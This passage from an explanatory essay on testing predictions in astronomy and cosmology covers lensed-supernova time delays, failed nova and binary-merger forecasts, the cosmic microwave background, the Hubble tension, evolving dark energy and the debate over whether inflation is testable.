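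All but one of the models predicted the brightness well. Kelly and colleagues found that the positions predicted by Diego's team, Grillo's team and a sixth team led by Jauzac all matched the observed one within their expected errors. Timing was the hardest test. Only the Grillo and Zitrin ranges include the measured delay, and Zitrin's was wide enough to include any delay up to about 16 months. If we treat the stated errors as bell curves, a delay of 376 days was roughly ten times as probable under Grillo's model as under Zitrin's, because Grillo's team had risked a narrower range.

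The models that missed either had the mass slightly wrong or gave error ranges that were too narrow. Their failure does not count against general relativity, because the model that passed used the same theory. Treu and colleagues had warned that the ranges might be too narrow, since they covered only statistical error. For example, they left out the possibility that adding a uniform sheet of mass to a lens and rescaling the rest can change the delays without moving any image. All the teams also assumed the same value for the Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion of the universe. A 3% error in that value would shift a delay of a year by about ten days.

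The history of Diego's model shows why a single success should not be given too much weight. His team's first prediction, made with older data, was 375 ± 25 days, within a day or so of the measured delay. When the team corrected some mistaken inputs, including the redshift of one background galaxy, and added better data, the prediction changed to 262 days, so the first one seems to have been right by luck.

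Zitrin and Jauzac's team also revised their predictions after 30 October. Neither used new observations, and Jauzac's team had a good reason: the standard software could distort the delays by placing the images of one supernova at slightly different points in the distant galaxy. Kelly and colleagues still did not count the revised versions as blind. The test also probed the cluster's gravity at only a few points, so a model that passed could still be wrong elsewhere.

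### The merger predicted for 2022

*Prediction of a Red Nova Outburst in KIC 9832227* (Molnar, Van Noord and colleagues, 2017) forecast that two stars would merge in 2022.2 ± 0.7. The stars touch and orbit each other every 11 hours. A merger should produce a red nova, an outburst that in this case would have been visible to the naked eye.

The forecast relied on one earlier example. In 2008 a star called V1309 Scorpii flared up, and astronomers found that a survey had been photographing it for years. It had been a touching pair whose orbital period shrank faster and faster, following the curve

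P(t) = P₀ × exp(τ / (t − t₀))

where P₀ is the original period, t₀ is roughly the date of the merger and τ sets how sharply the period falls. Before the merger t is less than t₀, so the exponent is negative, and it grows in size as the date approaches. Molnar's team found that eclipses of KIC 9832227 recorded since 1999 fitted the same curve.

When they first suggested the merger in 2015, they set two conditions for taking it seriously. The period had to be changing faster than in similar pairs that were not about to merge, and they had to rule out a distant third star, which could make the eclipses seem early or late by moving the pair towards or away from us. By 2017 they thought the system had met both conditions, and they asked for further measurements.

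Socia, Welsh and colleagues (2018), in *KIC 9832227*, tested the merger curve against unused observations from 2003, which fell in a gap in the record between 1999 and 2007. The observations came from the Vulcan project, which had used a small telescope in California to search for planets around other stars. The curve implied when the 2003 eclipses should have happened, so this was a retrodiction, and Socia and colleagues hoped that it would strengthen the forecast. The eclipses had not happened at the times the curve implied. The telescope's timing did not cause the mismatch, because they had checked it against another pair of stars with a very steady period and found it accurate to within 20 seconds.

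They then rechecked the eclipse time from 1999 and got a result about an hour later than the one Molnar's team had used. Astronomers number days in two ways, one starting at noon and the other at midnight. The published description of the 1999 survey left out the half day between them, although a preprint had included it. Because these stars complete an orbit in 11 hours, the 12-hour error looked like an error of only one hour in a neighbouring eclipse, and the false point fell almost exactly on the merger curve. Molnar himself confirmed the error by showing that, at the time given in the survey's records, the star would have been below the horizon at Los Alamos, where the survey made its observations.

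The failure therefore came from an assumption about how to read the data. Astronomers still think that touching stars can merge and cause red novae. The period of KIC 9832227 does vary, and in 2017 its eclipses came 40 minutes earlier than its average period in the preceding years implied, but many touching pairs vary like this without merging. Astronomers could test the forecast before 2022 because it also implied when earlier eclipses should have occurred. The mistaken description had been in print since 2004, and someone checked it within about a year of the forecast, which had given them a reason to.

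### The missing outburst of OJ 287

Both sides agreed about what had gone wrong with the prediction for KIC 9832227, but the dispute over OJ 287 continues, partly because the sides disagree about what the theory predicted.

OJ 287 is the bright centre of a distant galaxy, with a jet of matter pointing almost straight at us. Photographs going back to 1888 show that it flares up about every 12 years, often twice within a year or two. In *Observational Implications of OJ 287's Predicted 2022 Disk Impact*, Valtonen, Dey and colleagues (2023) defend a model in which two black holes cause the flares. The larger has about 18 billion times the mass of the sun and is surrounded by a disc of hot gas. The smaller has about 150 million solar masses and crashes through the disc twice per orbit, throwing out a cloud of gas that later flares. The flares are unevenly spaced because the orbit slowly turns.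 A space telescope observed the flare that the model predicted for 2019, and the team says the time between that flare and one in 2007 is now known to within four hours.

The next big flare was due in 2022. The first estimate was July, when the sun would hide OJ 287 from telescopes on Earth. The team later changed this to 10 October, give or take ten days, when astronomers could watch. Komossa, Grupe and colleagues observed it by satellite every two or three days and saw no outburst (*Absence of the predicted 2022 October outburst of OJ 287*, 2023). In late October the object faded to about a third of its brightness.

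Komossa and colleagues considered whether the jet might have dimmed at the same time as the flare and hidden it. The cloud of hot gas should still have changed the balance of visible and ultraviolet light, but they found no such change. A smaller flare that the model predicted for December 2021 also did not appear. They estimated the mass of the large black hole from the speed of the gas around it and got about 130 million solar masses, less than a hundredth of what the model needs. They prefer models with a lighter black hole, which predict outbursts only to within about a year.

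Valtonen and colleagues reply that the October date came from what they call a toy model, not from their main model. Predicting when the small black hole will hit the disc requires knowing the disc's position, which changes because the small black hole's gravity bends the disc up and down. They had not calculated the disc's position for 2022, so they used the toy model, which matched up variations in the brightness of the jet and put the disc some 500 times the Earth–sun distance below its average level. Late in 2022 they went back to simulations from 2006 and found that the disc should have been close to its average level. In that case the big flare would have come in the summer, when nobody on Earth could see it.

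On this reading, the missing outburst refuted only an auxiliary assumption about the level of the disc. The reply is more than an excuse, since the July date was published before the October one and the simulations were 16 years old. But it also means that nobody could check the main model's prediction of a big flare in 2022, so that prediction should not raise the model's probability. The team gave observers a date with a ten-day margin, so it was reasonable for them to treat it as a prediction.

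Valtonen and colleagues offer other evidence from the same season. A flash of unusually blue light in February 2022 resembled one from 2005, and the gap between them matched their calculated 6,160 days to within a day. The match is impressive, but they obtained the exact figure only after the flash, when they added 20 days for the position of the disc. They also link two other flares to the small black hole, but these are weaker evidence because they had not expected either one.

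The next direct test of the model is a pair of big flares due in 2031 and 2032. Astronomers may be able to settle the disagreement about mass sooner. Valtonen and colleagues argue that the disc is strongly magnetic and gives off little visible light, so its faintness does not show that the black hole is small. They also say that no mass below about 15 billion suns can reproduce the record of flares. Komossa and colleagues' estimate from the moving gas is a separate argument, and astronomers can improve it without waiting for an outburst.

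### The late nova

The forecasts for T Coronae Borealis, a star that erupts about every 80 years, have failed in a more ordinary way. Few astronomers doubt the basic mechanism. A white dwarf, the dense remains of a dead star, pulls hydrogen from a red giant orbiting with it, and the hydrogen explodes when enough has piled up. In principle, astronomers could predict the date from the amount already there, the rate at which more arrives and the amount needed to set off the explosion. But Bradley Schaefer, who has made several of the forecasts, says in *Why hasn't the 'Blaze Star' exploded yet?* that astronomers cannot accurately measure either the rate or the amount needed.

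They have therefore relied on the star's past behaviour. It erupted in 1866 and 1946, and Schaefer (2023), in *The recurrent nova T CrB had prior eruptions observed near December 1787*, argues that it also erupted in 1217 and 1787. The star brightened some years before the 1946 eruption and then dimmed shortly before it. When it brightened again around 2015, Schaefer used this pattern to forecast an eruption in 2025.5 ± 1.3. After it began to dim in March 2023, he revised the forecast to 2024.4 ± 0.3.

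The star had still not erupted by mid-November 2026, and the narrower forecast has failed worse than the wider one. The eruption was by then about two and a half years overdue on the narrower forecast, more than eight times its stated error. On the wider forecast it was less than a year and a half overdue, just outside the range. If a range of this kind is meant to hold about two-thirds of the time, the wider forecast's miss is unremarkable.

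The prediction's weak point was its assumption that the dimming of 2023 was the same kind of event as the one before 1946. The two matched in blue light but not in yellow-green light. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-wavelength study of the pre-eruption dip*, found that X-rays from the star rose while its visible and ultraviolet light faded. They attribute this to a drop in the rate at which gas was reaching the white dwarf. If so, the dimming may have been a sign that the explosion would come later.

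In a second paper, *When will T Coronae Borealis next erupt as a nova?* (2026), Pei's group estimated how much gas might be missing. The bright phase before 1946 lasted 3,665 days and gave off about 40% more light than the recent one, which lasted 3,331 days. If light is a fair guide to the supply of gas, the shortfall is

1.4 × 3,665 − 3,331 = 1,800 days

of gas at the recent high rate, or nearly five years' worth. On this reckoning the eruption should come no earlier than about May 2029. In its quiet state the star takes in gas 28 times more slowly, and making up the shortfall would then take 138 years. The authors treat these figures as illustrations. They also describe a quite different possibility, in which a new dimming that they saw in 2026 is the true match for the earlier one and the eruption comes around December 2026.

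Other forecasters have used the dates alone. The three known average gaps between eruptions are 81.4, 78.4 and 79.75 years. Pei and colleagues used these to calculate a 30% chance of an eruption between 11 July and the end of 2026, but leaving out one gap at a time gave results from 20% to 64%. In *The Recurrent Nova TCrB*, Sello (2026) predicts an eruption on 26 February 2027, with an error of about a month. He adjusted the weights in his formula to fit the last two eruptions, then extended them in a straight line. A straight line fits any two points, so the fit is no evidence that the method works. Sello also lists six dates, four of which had already passed, that another astronomer had derived by counting whole orbits of the two stars.

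None of these misses has done much damage to the theory that gas builds up and explodes, because they refute only particular assumptions about how closely one cycle resembles another. Keeping the theory is reasonable, given how poorly astronomers know the rate and the trigger, but the same uncertainty makes the theory hard to test by waiting. Elizabeth Hays of NASA said in the same article that she would be a little surprised if the star lasted until 2030. If it did, a supporter could still explain the delay by a low supply of gas. The eruption will be a better test, because its date will rule out at least some of the competing accounts.

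### A supernova due back in about 70 years

Gravitational lensing can give much firmer dates than a nova can, but those dates may be far in the future. In August 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed a supernova behind another galaxy cluster, MACS J0308.9+2645. Larison, Pierel and colleagues (2026), in *SN Ares*, report that the supernova's galaxy appears three times and that the supernova has so far appeared in only one of the images. The arrangement of the cluster and the galaxy implies, whichever model one uses, that this was the first of three arrivals of the supernova's light. The models also give dates for the other two.

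| Lens model | Second appearance, years after the first | Third appearance, years after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Lenstool | 70 ± 1 | 73 ± 1 |
| Glafic | 72 ± 2 | 77 ± 4 |
| AstroLensPy | 76.4 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 0.4 |

The second appearance should therefore come between about 2095 and 2102. As with Refsdal, the stated errors look too small, since the first and last models disagree by more than six years but each has a stated error of about a year or less. The distances are one weakness, because only two of the background galaxies used in each of these models have redshifts measured from a spectrum. The astronomers have scheduled more such measurements for early 2027.

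The dates also depend on the Hubble constant. Larison and colleagues estimate that lowering it by 3 kilometres per second per megaparsec, from the value of 70 that they assumed, would add about five years to the wait, although simple proportion gives about three. Astronomers could therefore use the date of the second appearance to measure the constant precisely, as they hope to do sooner with supernova Requiem. They will have time to improve the models first, but they will need to keep the original predictions to judge how good the models of 2026 were.

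The cluster should magnify the second appearance about five times, much as it did the first. A third appearance should follow a few years later, but it will be much fainter, magnified only about 1.5 times.

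## Cosmology: predicting unseen evidence in a single universe

Astronomers who miss one nova can wait for another, but cosmologists have only one universe to study, and the events that shaped it ended billions of years ago. They therefore rely on predicting what unexamined traces of those events will show.

### Traces of past events

Carol Cleland has defended this way of working in three papers, beginning with *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001). She relies on an asymmetry in time that the philosopher David Lewis had described. Suppose a ball breaks a window. To predict this, someone would have to know the ball's speed, the strength of the glass and whether anyone was about to catch the ball. Afterwards, a few of the hundreds of splinters on the floor are enough to show that a window broke. Most events leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer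 them.

In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), Cleland argues that this is why historical scientists can do without experiments. They start with puzzling traces, think of several explanations, and search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. For example, the iridium layer alone was not enough to establish what killed the dinosaurs, because volcanoes might have carried the metal up from deep in the Earth. Geologists then found grains of quartz in the layer with a kind of damage that impacts produce but, so far as anyone knows, eruptions do not.

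A failed search usually proves less than a successful one. Cleland accepts in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011) that predictions about traces are often too vague to refute a hypothesis. If geologists had never found the asteroid's crater, for instance, they could reasonably have supposed that it lay on sea floor that has since sunk into the Earth's interior.

Derek Turner thinks Cleland is too optimistic about how much evidence survives. In *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), he points out that experimenters can often learn from their background theories how to produce new evidence, while palaeontologists often learn from theirs that the evidence has gone. Flesh rots, rivers wear away rock, and heat destroys fossils. Two explanations of an event may then be impossible to tell apart, even if the event originally left thousands of traces.

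One of Turner's examples was the colour of dinosaurs, which he thought nobody would ever know. Within a few years, researchers identified the remains of pigment-bearing structures in fossil feathers, and by 2010 they had concluded that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had a tail striped reddish-brown and white. Turner took up the case again in *A Second Look at the Colors of the Dinosaurs* (2016). The case shows that people are bad at guessing which traces are beyond recovery. But his general point still holds, because an event can leave many traces without any of them distinguishing between two particular explanations of it.

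Cosmology has extreme examples of both surviving and lost evidence. Some light has crossed space for 13.8 billion years with little change except the stretching of its waves. But if the very early universe went through inflation, a burst of rapid expansion, this would have diluted nearly every trace of what came before.

### Radiation from a hot beginning

In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman were working on George Gamow's idea that the lightest elements formed in a hot, dense early universe. They realised that the radiation from that time should still fill space, although expansion would have cooled it. When every length in the universe doubles, the density of matter falls to an eighth and the temperature of the radiation falls by half, so

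temperature now = temperature then × (matter density now ÷ matter density then)^(1/3)

In round figures, Alpher and Herman's theory of the elements required a density of 10⁻⁶ grams per cubic centimetre when the temperature was 600 million kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). They took the present density to be about 10⁻³⁰ grams per cubic centimetre. The density had therefore fallen by a factor of 10²⁴ and the temperature by a factor of 10⁸, to about 6 kelvin. They published a figure of about 5 kelvin.

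Hardly anyone looked for the radiation. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories reported that their antenna in New Jersey was picking up microwave noise they could not explain. The noise was equally strong in every direction and corresponded to a temperature of 3.5 ± 1.0 kelvin. They had already ruled out radio interference from New York and cleaned pigeon droppings out of the antenna. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, which had independently predicted the radiation and was building a detector to find it, identified it as the source of the noise.

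The main rival at the time was the steady-state theory, in which the universe has always looked much as it does now and new matter appears as old matter spreads out. It gave no reason to expect such radiation, so the discovery strongly favoured a hot beginning. The temperature was weaker evidence, because the predicted value depended on a poorly known density, and Gamow's estimates had run as high as 50 kelvin.

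Supporters of the steady-state theory suggested that the microwaves were starlight that dust had absorbed and re-emitted. Dust at many distances should produce a blend of spectra, whereas radiation from a hot, opaque early universe should have the spectrum of a body at a single temperature. In 1990 scientists working with NASA's COBE satellite published a spectrum that matched a single temperature, which they later measured as 2.725 kelvin. In their final analysis, the measured spectrum differed from the ideal curve by less than 50 parts per million of the peak brightness.

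If expansion has cooled the cosmic microwave background, the radiation must have been warmer in the past. When light from a distant gas cloud has redshift z, the radiation around that cloud should have had a temperature of 2.725 × (1 + z) kelvin when the light left it. In 2008 Raghunathan Srianand and colleagues studied carbon monoxide in a cloud at a redshift of 2.418, where the formula gives 9.3 kelvin. They measured 9.15 ± 0.72 kelvin from the excitation of the molecules.

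The lack of controlled experiments does not explain most of the 17-year wait between the prediction of the cosmic microwave background and its discovery. In 1941 Andrew McKellar had calculated a temperature of 2.3 kelvin from cyanogen molecules between the stars of our galaxy. This evidence was published seven years before the prediction, but nobody connected the two before the discovery.

### Sound waves in the early universe

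In 1970, James Peebles and Jer Yu in the United States and Rashid Sunyaev and Yakov Zel'dovich in the Soviet Union worked out that the microwave background should also contain a pattern. For about its first 380,000 years, the universe was so hot that electrons moved freely and scattered light, which bound light and ordinary matter into a single fluid. Gravity pulled this fluid into slightly denser regions and the pressure of the light pushed it out again, creating sound waves. When the universe had cooled enough for atoms to form, the light escaped with a pattern that shows the waves as they were at that time.

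Waves of one particular length had just fully compressed when this happened, so they should have left the strongest mark. Shorter waves that had compressed and rebounded should have left another, and still shorter waves should have left more, producing a series of peaks. Cosmologists describe the size of a feature on the sky by its multipole, l, which is roughly 180 divided by its width in degrees. The first peak's position depends on the geometry of space, because curved space acts like a lens. In a flat universe the peak should fall near l = 200 to 220. Marc Kamionkowski, David Spergel and Naoshi Sugiyama showed in 1994 that in an open universe it should fall near 200/√Ω, where Ω is the density of the universe as a fraction of the density that would make space flat. Many astronomers then thought Ω was about 0.3, which would put the peak at about l = 365.

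The 1970 calculations had one serious failure. They assumed that all matter was ordinary, and ordinary matter could not start to clump until the radiation stopped pushing it apart. Since then the universe has stretched about 1,100-fold, and clumps grow at most in proportion. To become galaxies by now, regions would have had to start about one part in 1,100 denser than average, which would have made the radiation vary by about a third as much, or 3 parts in 10,000. Observers looked for variations of that size through the 1970s and early 1980s and did not find them.

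In 1982 Peebles changed the auxiliary assumption. If most matter is dark matter, which light does not push on, it could have begun clumping earlier, and variations of a few parts per million in the radiation would have been enough. COBE detected variations of about 1 part in 100,000 in 1992. Dark matter also led to new predictions about the heights of the peaks, which nobody had yet measured, so it was more than a convenient way to rescue the theory.

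Physicists measured the first peak clearly in 2000, using microwave detectors flown on balloons. The BOOMERanG team, whose balloon had circled Antarctica, put it at l = 197 ± 6, which clearly ruled out an open universe with Ω = 0.3. The next year, a fuller analysis of the same flight found peaks at 213, 541 and 845. Later measurements by the European satellite Planck put them at about 220, 538 and 810.

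| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature today | about 5 K (1948) | 2.725 K |
| Temperature at redshift 2.418 | 9.3 K | 9.15 ± 0.72 K |
| Size of the variations | about 3 in 10,000 with ordinary matter only; a few per million with dark matter (1982) | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Position of the first peak | l = 200–220 if space is flat; about 365 if Ω = 0.3 | l = 220 |
| Density of ordinary matter\* | 0.020 ± 0.002, from deuterium | 0.0224 ± 0.0002, from the peaks |

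\* As a fraction of the density that would make space flat if the Hubble constant were 100.

The last row compares two separate kinds of evidence about the density of ordinary matter. Ordinary matter adds weight to the fluid, which raises the first and third peaks relative to the second. The amount of ordinary matter also affected how much deuterium survived the nuclear reactions of the first few minutes, and astronomers can measure deuterium in distant gas clouds. The first balloon results implied a density of about 0.03, and some cosmologists wondered whether the theory might be wrong. Better data lowered the estimate to 0.022 the following year.

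The sound waves should also have slightly polarised the radiation, in a pattern whose peaks fall between those of the temperature pattern. By 2002 the temperature measurements had largely fixed this prediction, and that year physicists using the DASI telescope at the South Pole detected the polarisation at about the expected strength. Cosmologists could therefore keep testing their model without rerunning the early universe, by deriving new consequences from the same few numbers.

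### What one sky can't settle

Theories of the early universe predict the statistics of the warm and cool spots on the sky, not their positions. One such statistic is the power, which is the average strength of the variations at each multipole. Our sky is one random draw from the possibilities a theory allows, so the power we measure can differ from the true average even if the instrument is perfect, an effect called cosmic variance.

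The pattern at multipole l consists of 2l + 1 independent numbers. To estimate the power, cosmologists square these numbers and take the average. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the fractional uncertainty of the result is

√(2 ÷ (2l + 1))

This uncertainty is 63% at l = 2, where there are only five numbers, about 7% at the first peak and 3% at l = 1,000. Cosmologists can reduce it by averaging neighbouring multipoles, because the theory predicts a smooth curve. Averaging the 31 multipoles centred on the first peak reduces the uncertainty to about 1.2%. The largest scales have too few multipoles for averaging to help much.

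The power of the cosmic microwave background at l = 2 is oddly low. The standard model predicts about 1,000 μK², but Planck measured about 230. Because this power is estimated from only five random numbers, a value that low or lower should occur on roughly one sky in 20. The low value could be a sign of new physics or a mild coincidence. A laboratory scientist would repeat the measurement to find out, but a better map of our sky would show the same five numbers.

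Kamionkowski and Abraham Loeb suggested a partial way around this in 1997. Gas in a distant galaxy cluster scatters the microwave background and polarises it, and the amount of polarisation depends on the pattern at l = 2 as seen from that cluster. Measuring this polarisation in many clusters would give some information about how the microwave background looks from elsewhere. However, the signal is extremely faint and the regions visible from the clusters overlap with ours, so the method would only reduce the uncertainty.

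### Two values for the Hubble constant

The best-known disagreement in cosmology is over the Hubble constant, and cosmic variance has little to do with it. One way to find the constant is to measure galaxies' distances and how fast they are receding. Adam Riess and colleagues use geometry to find the distances of nearby Cepheids, stars that pulsate more slowly the brighter they are. They then use Cepheids in other galaxies to find the true brightness of type Ia supernovae, exploding white dwarfs that are visible much further away. In 2022 they obtained 73.04 ± 1.04 kilometres per second per megaparsec.

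The other way starts from the distance that sound waves could travel before the light escaped. The standard model gives this distance, which expansion has since stretched to about 480 million light years. Planck's measurements show that this length covers about 0.6 degrees of the sky. The length and the angle together give the distance to the microwave background, and the model then implies how fast the universe should be expanding now. Planck's 2018 result was 67.4 ± 0.5. This is a prediction of today's expansion rate from evidence about the early universe, and if the local measurement is right, the prediction has failed by about five times the combined error.

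Duhem's problem applies here, because the fault could lie in the standard model or in either set of measurements. Some astronomers suspected that Cepheids in distant galaxies seemed too bright because neighbouring stars blended with them. In 2024 Riess and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope, which separates the stars much better, and rejected this explanation with great confidence. Wendy Freedman and colleagues, who use several kinds of star, published a value of 70.4 with an error of about 1.9 in 2025, which is too close to both earlier values to decide between them. Later that year a large collaboration, the H0 Distance Network, combined many overlapping ways of measuring distance and got 73.50 ± 0.81. This makes an error in measuring any single type of star a less likely explanation, although it can't exclude an error that several methods share.

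Delays between the images of a lensed supernova provide a check on the Hubble constant that uses neither Cepheids nor the early universe. Pierel, Coulter and colleagues (2026) report in *A New Era for Supernova Science with the James Webb Space Telescope* that supernova Refsdal has given 64.8 or 66.6 km/s/Mpc, depending on how the lens models are weighted. Supernova H0pe has given 75.7 (+8.1, −5.5) and supernova Encore 66.9 (+11.2, −8.1). Larison and colleagues, who add a fourth supernova, note that the values run from 65 to 76. These values cover the whole range in dispute, and most are too imprecise to distinguish between 67 and 73.

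### Waiting for supernova Requiem

A longer delay would give a more precise answer, because an error of a few days in timing the images would matter much less. Astronomers found supernova Requiem in Hubble images from 2016, after noticing that three points of light behind the cluster MACS J0138.0−2155 had vanished by 2019. A fourth image has yet to arrive. In 2023 they discovered a second supernova, Encore, in the same galaxy as Requiem, which makes MACS J0138.0−2155 the only cluster known to have lensed two supernovae from one galaxy.

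Suyu, Acebron and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmology with supernova Encore in the strong lensing cluster MACS J0138-2155*, organised a blind forecast. Seven teams built models from the same 23 images of background galaxies and supernovae without seeing one another's results. A colleague outside the teams checked the submissions before anyone compared them. The delay between a supernova's images is inversely proportional to the Hubble constant. The four models that fitted the images best predicted that a fourth image would arrive between April and December 2026 if the constant is 73, and between March and November 2027 if it is 67.

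| Forecast | If the constant is 73 | If it is 70 | If it is about 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suyu and colleagues | April–December 2026 | | March–November 2027 |
| Hubble observing plan | June–November 2026 | | April–September 2027 |
| Bazzanini and colleagues | | January–May 2027 | |

The second row comes from *Requiem's Return* (Pierel, Suyu and colleagues, 2025), a plan to watch the cluster with Hubble about once a month whenever the sun is out of the way. It scheduled five visits between June and the start of October 2026, with more to follow. The third row comes from a newer model in *A new H0 measurement with SNe Requiem and Encore using Gravity.jl* (Bazzanini, Di Rosa and colleagues, 2026), which gives a delay of about 3,900 days, plus or minus 70 days, if the Hubble constant is 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec. With a delay that long, each extra month lowers the inferred constant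 by about 0.5.

Requiem's fourth image had apparently not been seen by October 2026. That month, Meena, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *How much can shape degeneracies affect the Hubble constant measurement?*, expected it within a year, and Pierel and Coulter's review also described it as still to come. If it has not appeared by the end of 2026, that will favour the lower value, but not decisively. If we again treat the stated ranges as bell curves, an arrival after December has a probability of about 16% for a constant of 73 and a little over 90% for 67, so the likelihood ratio is about 6 to 1.

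The sun hides the cluster for about five months each year, and in 2026 Hubble's planned visits did not resume until June. If the same happens in 2027 and the constant is close to 70, the image could arrive during the gap, which Bazzanini and colleagues' forecast covers. Hubble might then not see it until it was already fading.

The forecasts have also changed a lot. ESA's *Hubble spots three images of a distant supernova* (2021) gave the date as 2037. A later observing proposal on the website of STScI, the institute that runs Hubble's science programme, gave about 2033. The current models use Webb images and extra spectra that did not exist in 2021, which is a good reason to prefer them. Still, the forecast has moved by about ten years, while the dates predicted using the values 67 and 73 are only 11 months apart.

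Blind comparison of models protects against wishful thinking, but it can't reveal a mistake the models all share. Meena and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Adding a little mass to some parts of the cluster and removing it from others could change the bending of light in ways that cancel exactly at every observed image. The images would stay where they are, so fitting a model to their positions could not reveal the change. But the strength of gravity along the light's routes would change, and so would the delays. Doubling the amounts of mass added and removed would also leave the images in place.

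Meena and colleagues therefore limited the rearrangements by other means, requiring that no region have negative mass and that the cluster still form the same number of images, in the same order of arrival. Of 500 rearrangements, 214 passed. These shifted Encore's measured delay of 39.8 days by about 7 days, or 17.5%. For the long delays, the paper gives shifts of about 60 days in the main text and about 112 in the summary, or roughly 1.5% and 3% of Requiem's delay. Suyu and colleagues expect to measure the Hubble constant to within 2–3% from the fourth image. The values 67 and 73 differ by nearly 9%, about three times an error of 3%. Including a hidden error of another 3% would raise the total error to just over 4%, and the gap would then be only about twice the error.

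Supernova Athena may provide a quicker check on this kind of modelling than Encore, which should return in about 2032. Hubble is watching for Athena to reappear by early March 2027 (Williams 2026, *NASA's Hubble Marks its 200,000th Orbit by Watching Lensed Supernova*). According to the Webb observing plan (STScI 2026), only Refsdal has so far allowed astronomers to test a predicted reappearance.

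### Dark energy that may be changing

The sound waves also affected how galaxies are distributed. Matter was slightly denser where the waves stopped, so pairs of galaxies should be a little more common at separations of about 480 million light years (after allowing for expansion). Daniel Eisenstein and colleagues found this excess in 2005 in a survey of nearly 47,000 galaxies. Because cosmologists know the length of this separation, they can trace how the universe has expanded by measuring how large it looks at different distances.

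The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has done this on a much larger scale. Dark energy is the name for whatever is making the expansion speed up. In the standard model it has a constant density, which corresponds to a ratio of pressure to density, w, of exactly −1. To test this, the DESI team let w vary:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today, so w₀ is the present value of w and wₐ describes how w has changed. If dark energy is constant, w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

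The team's March 2025 analysis used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with the microwave background, these data fit changing dark energy better than constant dark energy at 3.1 sigma, a level that chance alone would reach about once in 500 tries. Adding supernovae gives between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three catalogues is used. The Dark Energy Survey's catalogue gave the strongest result, with w₀ about −0.75 and wₐ about −0.86, which would mean that dark energy is weakening. When that survey's astronomers recalibrated their supernovae later in 2025, the result fell from 4.2 sigma, which chance alone would reach about once in 37,000 tries, to 3.2 sigma, or about once in 700.

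DESI's galaxy data alone fit constant dark energy reasonably well. The preference for dark energy that changes over time comes from combining data sets that disagree slightly, so a small error in any one of them could produce it. The supernova measurements depend on the assumption that distant type Ia supernovae are like nearby ones once astronomers have allowed for their known differences. The Webb telescope has made it possible to test this assumption beyond a redshift of about 2, where dark energy was too thin to have much effect and any unexpected brightness must therefore come from the supernovae themselves. According to Pierel and Coulter's review, there is a small deviation at a redshift of 2.9 but no sign of an extreme change, and a larger sample is needed to exclude smaller changes.

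Dark energy that changes over time would not explain the two values of the Hubble constant either. When cosmologists fit a model with it to data from DESI, the microwave background and supernovae together, the constant comes out at about 67 or slightly less. Physicists who try to reach 73 by changing the model usually modify its early universe instead, for example by adding a brief burst of energy that shortens the distance sound could travel. If both disagreements are real, the standard model may need two separate repairs, which is one reason to keep checking the measurements for errors.

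### Can inflation be wrong?

Inflation is supposed to have happened in the first tiny fraction of a second. Alan Guth proposed it in 1981 to explain why space is so nearly flat and why distant regions have the same temperature. Physicists soon realised that it would also stretch microscopic quantum fluctuations to enormous size, producing the slight unevenness from which galaxies grew. Most cosmologists accept some version of inflation, but in 2017 there was a public argument among cosmologists about whether any observation could refute it.

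*Pop Goes the Universe*, a *Scientific American* article by Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb, argued that no observation could test inflation. Inflation requires an energy field, and theorists can choose its properties and starting conditions to obtain almost any result. In many versions, inflation never stops everywhere and produces endless regions with different properties. Because every outcome occurs in some region, these versions do not predict what we should see in ours. The article also argued that Planck's data had ruled out the simplest versions and left ones that needed more carefully chosen starting conditions.

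Guth, David Kaiser, Andrei Linde and Yasunori Nomura replied in *A Cosmic Controversy*, a letter that 29 other scientists signed, including Stephen Hawking and Steven Weinberg. They said that inflation is a family of models, each of which makes definite predictions, and that physicists test the models one at a time. They added that particle physicists had also revised their standard model as evidence came in, and nobody called it unscientific. The simplest kinds of inflation had predicted that the universe is flat and that its variations follow a bell curve and are very slightly stronger on large scales. Observers later found all three.

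Individual models of inflation can fail. Inflation should produce gravitational waves, which would leave a distinctive twist in the polarisation of the microwave background. The ratio r compares the strength of these waves with that of the density variations. One of the simplest models gives r = 8/N, where N measures how long inflation lasted after it imprinted the patterns we now see, so r is 0.13 for a typical N of 60. By 2021, measurements from the BICEP and Keck telescopes at the South Pole had shown that r is below 0.036, so that model is wrong. Another old model, by Alexei Starobinsky, gives r = 12/N², or about 0.003 for the same N, which is consistent with the measurements.

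It is harder to say what evidence would count against the whole family of inflation models. In the early 1990s, astronomers could find only about 30% of the matter needed to make space flat. Many supporters of inflation still predicted flatness, and the position of the first peak later proved them right. This success deserves credit because the prediction was risky. But others had already built versions of inflation that produced an open universe, and they could have claimed success for inflation if the peak had appeared at l = 365. The result therefore supports the models that required flatness much more strongly than it supports inflation as a whole.

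A flexible family of models can still gain support if most of its plausible members predict the same thing. But the probability of the evidence under "inflation" is an average over all the models, weighted by plausibility, and it is hard to decide how plausible each one is. Ijjas and her colleagues think that nobody can calculate this average, especially if inflation produces infinitely many regions. Their opponents can reply that the same would be true of any broad idea in physics, and that researchers compare specific models in practice. That fairly describes good research, but it means that observers can keep rejecting models of inflation for decades without testing the idea those models share.

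A rival theory may help test inflation more than another list of failed models would. Ijjas and Steinhardt favour a universe that contracted before it expanded, and their version should produce no gravitational waves detectable in the polarisation. Finding the twist would therefore count heavily against their theory and in favour of inflation. Failing to find it would be weaker evidence against inflation, because r is too small to detect in some inflationary models. Physicists at the Simons Observatory in Chile hope to measure r to within about 0.003. That should reveal a value of 0.02, but Starobinsky's prediction is only about as large as the error.

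## Epidemiology: finding causes without assigning people to groups

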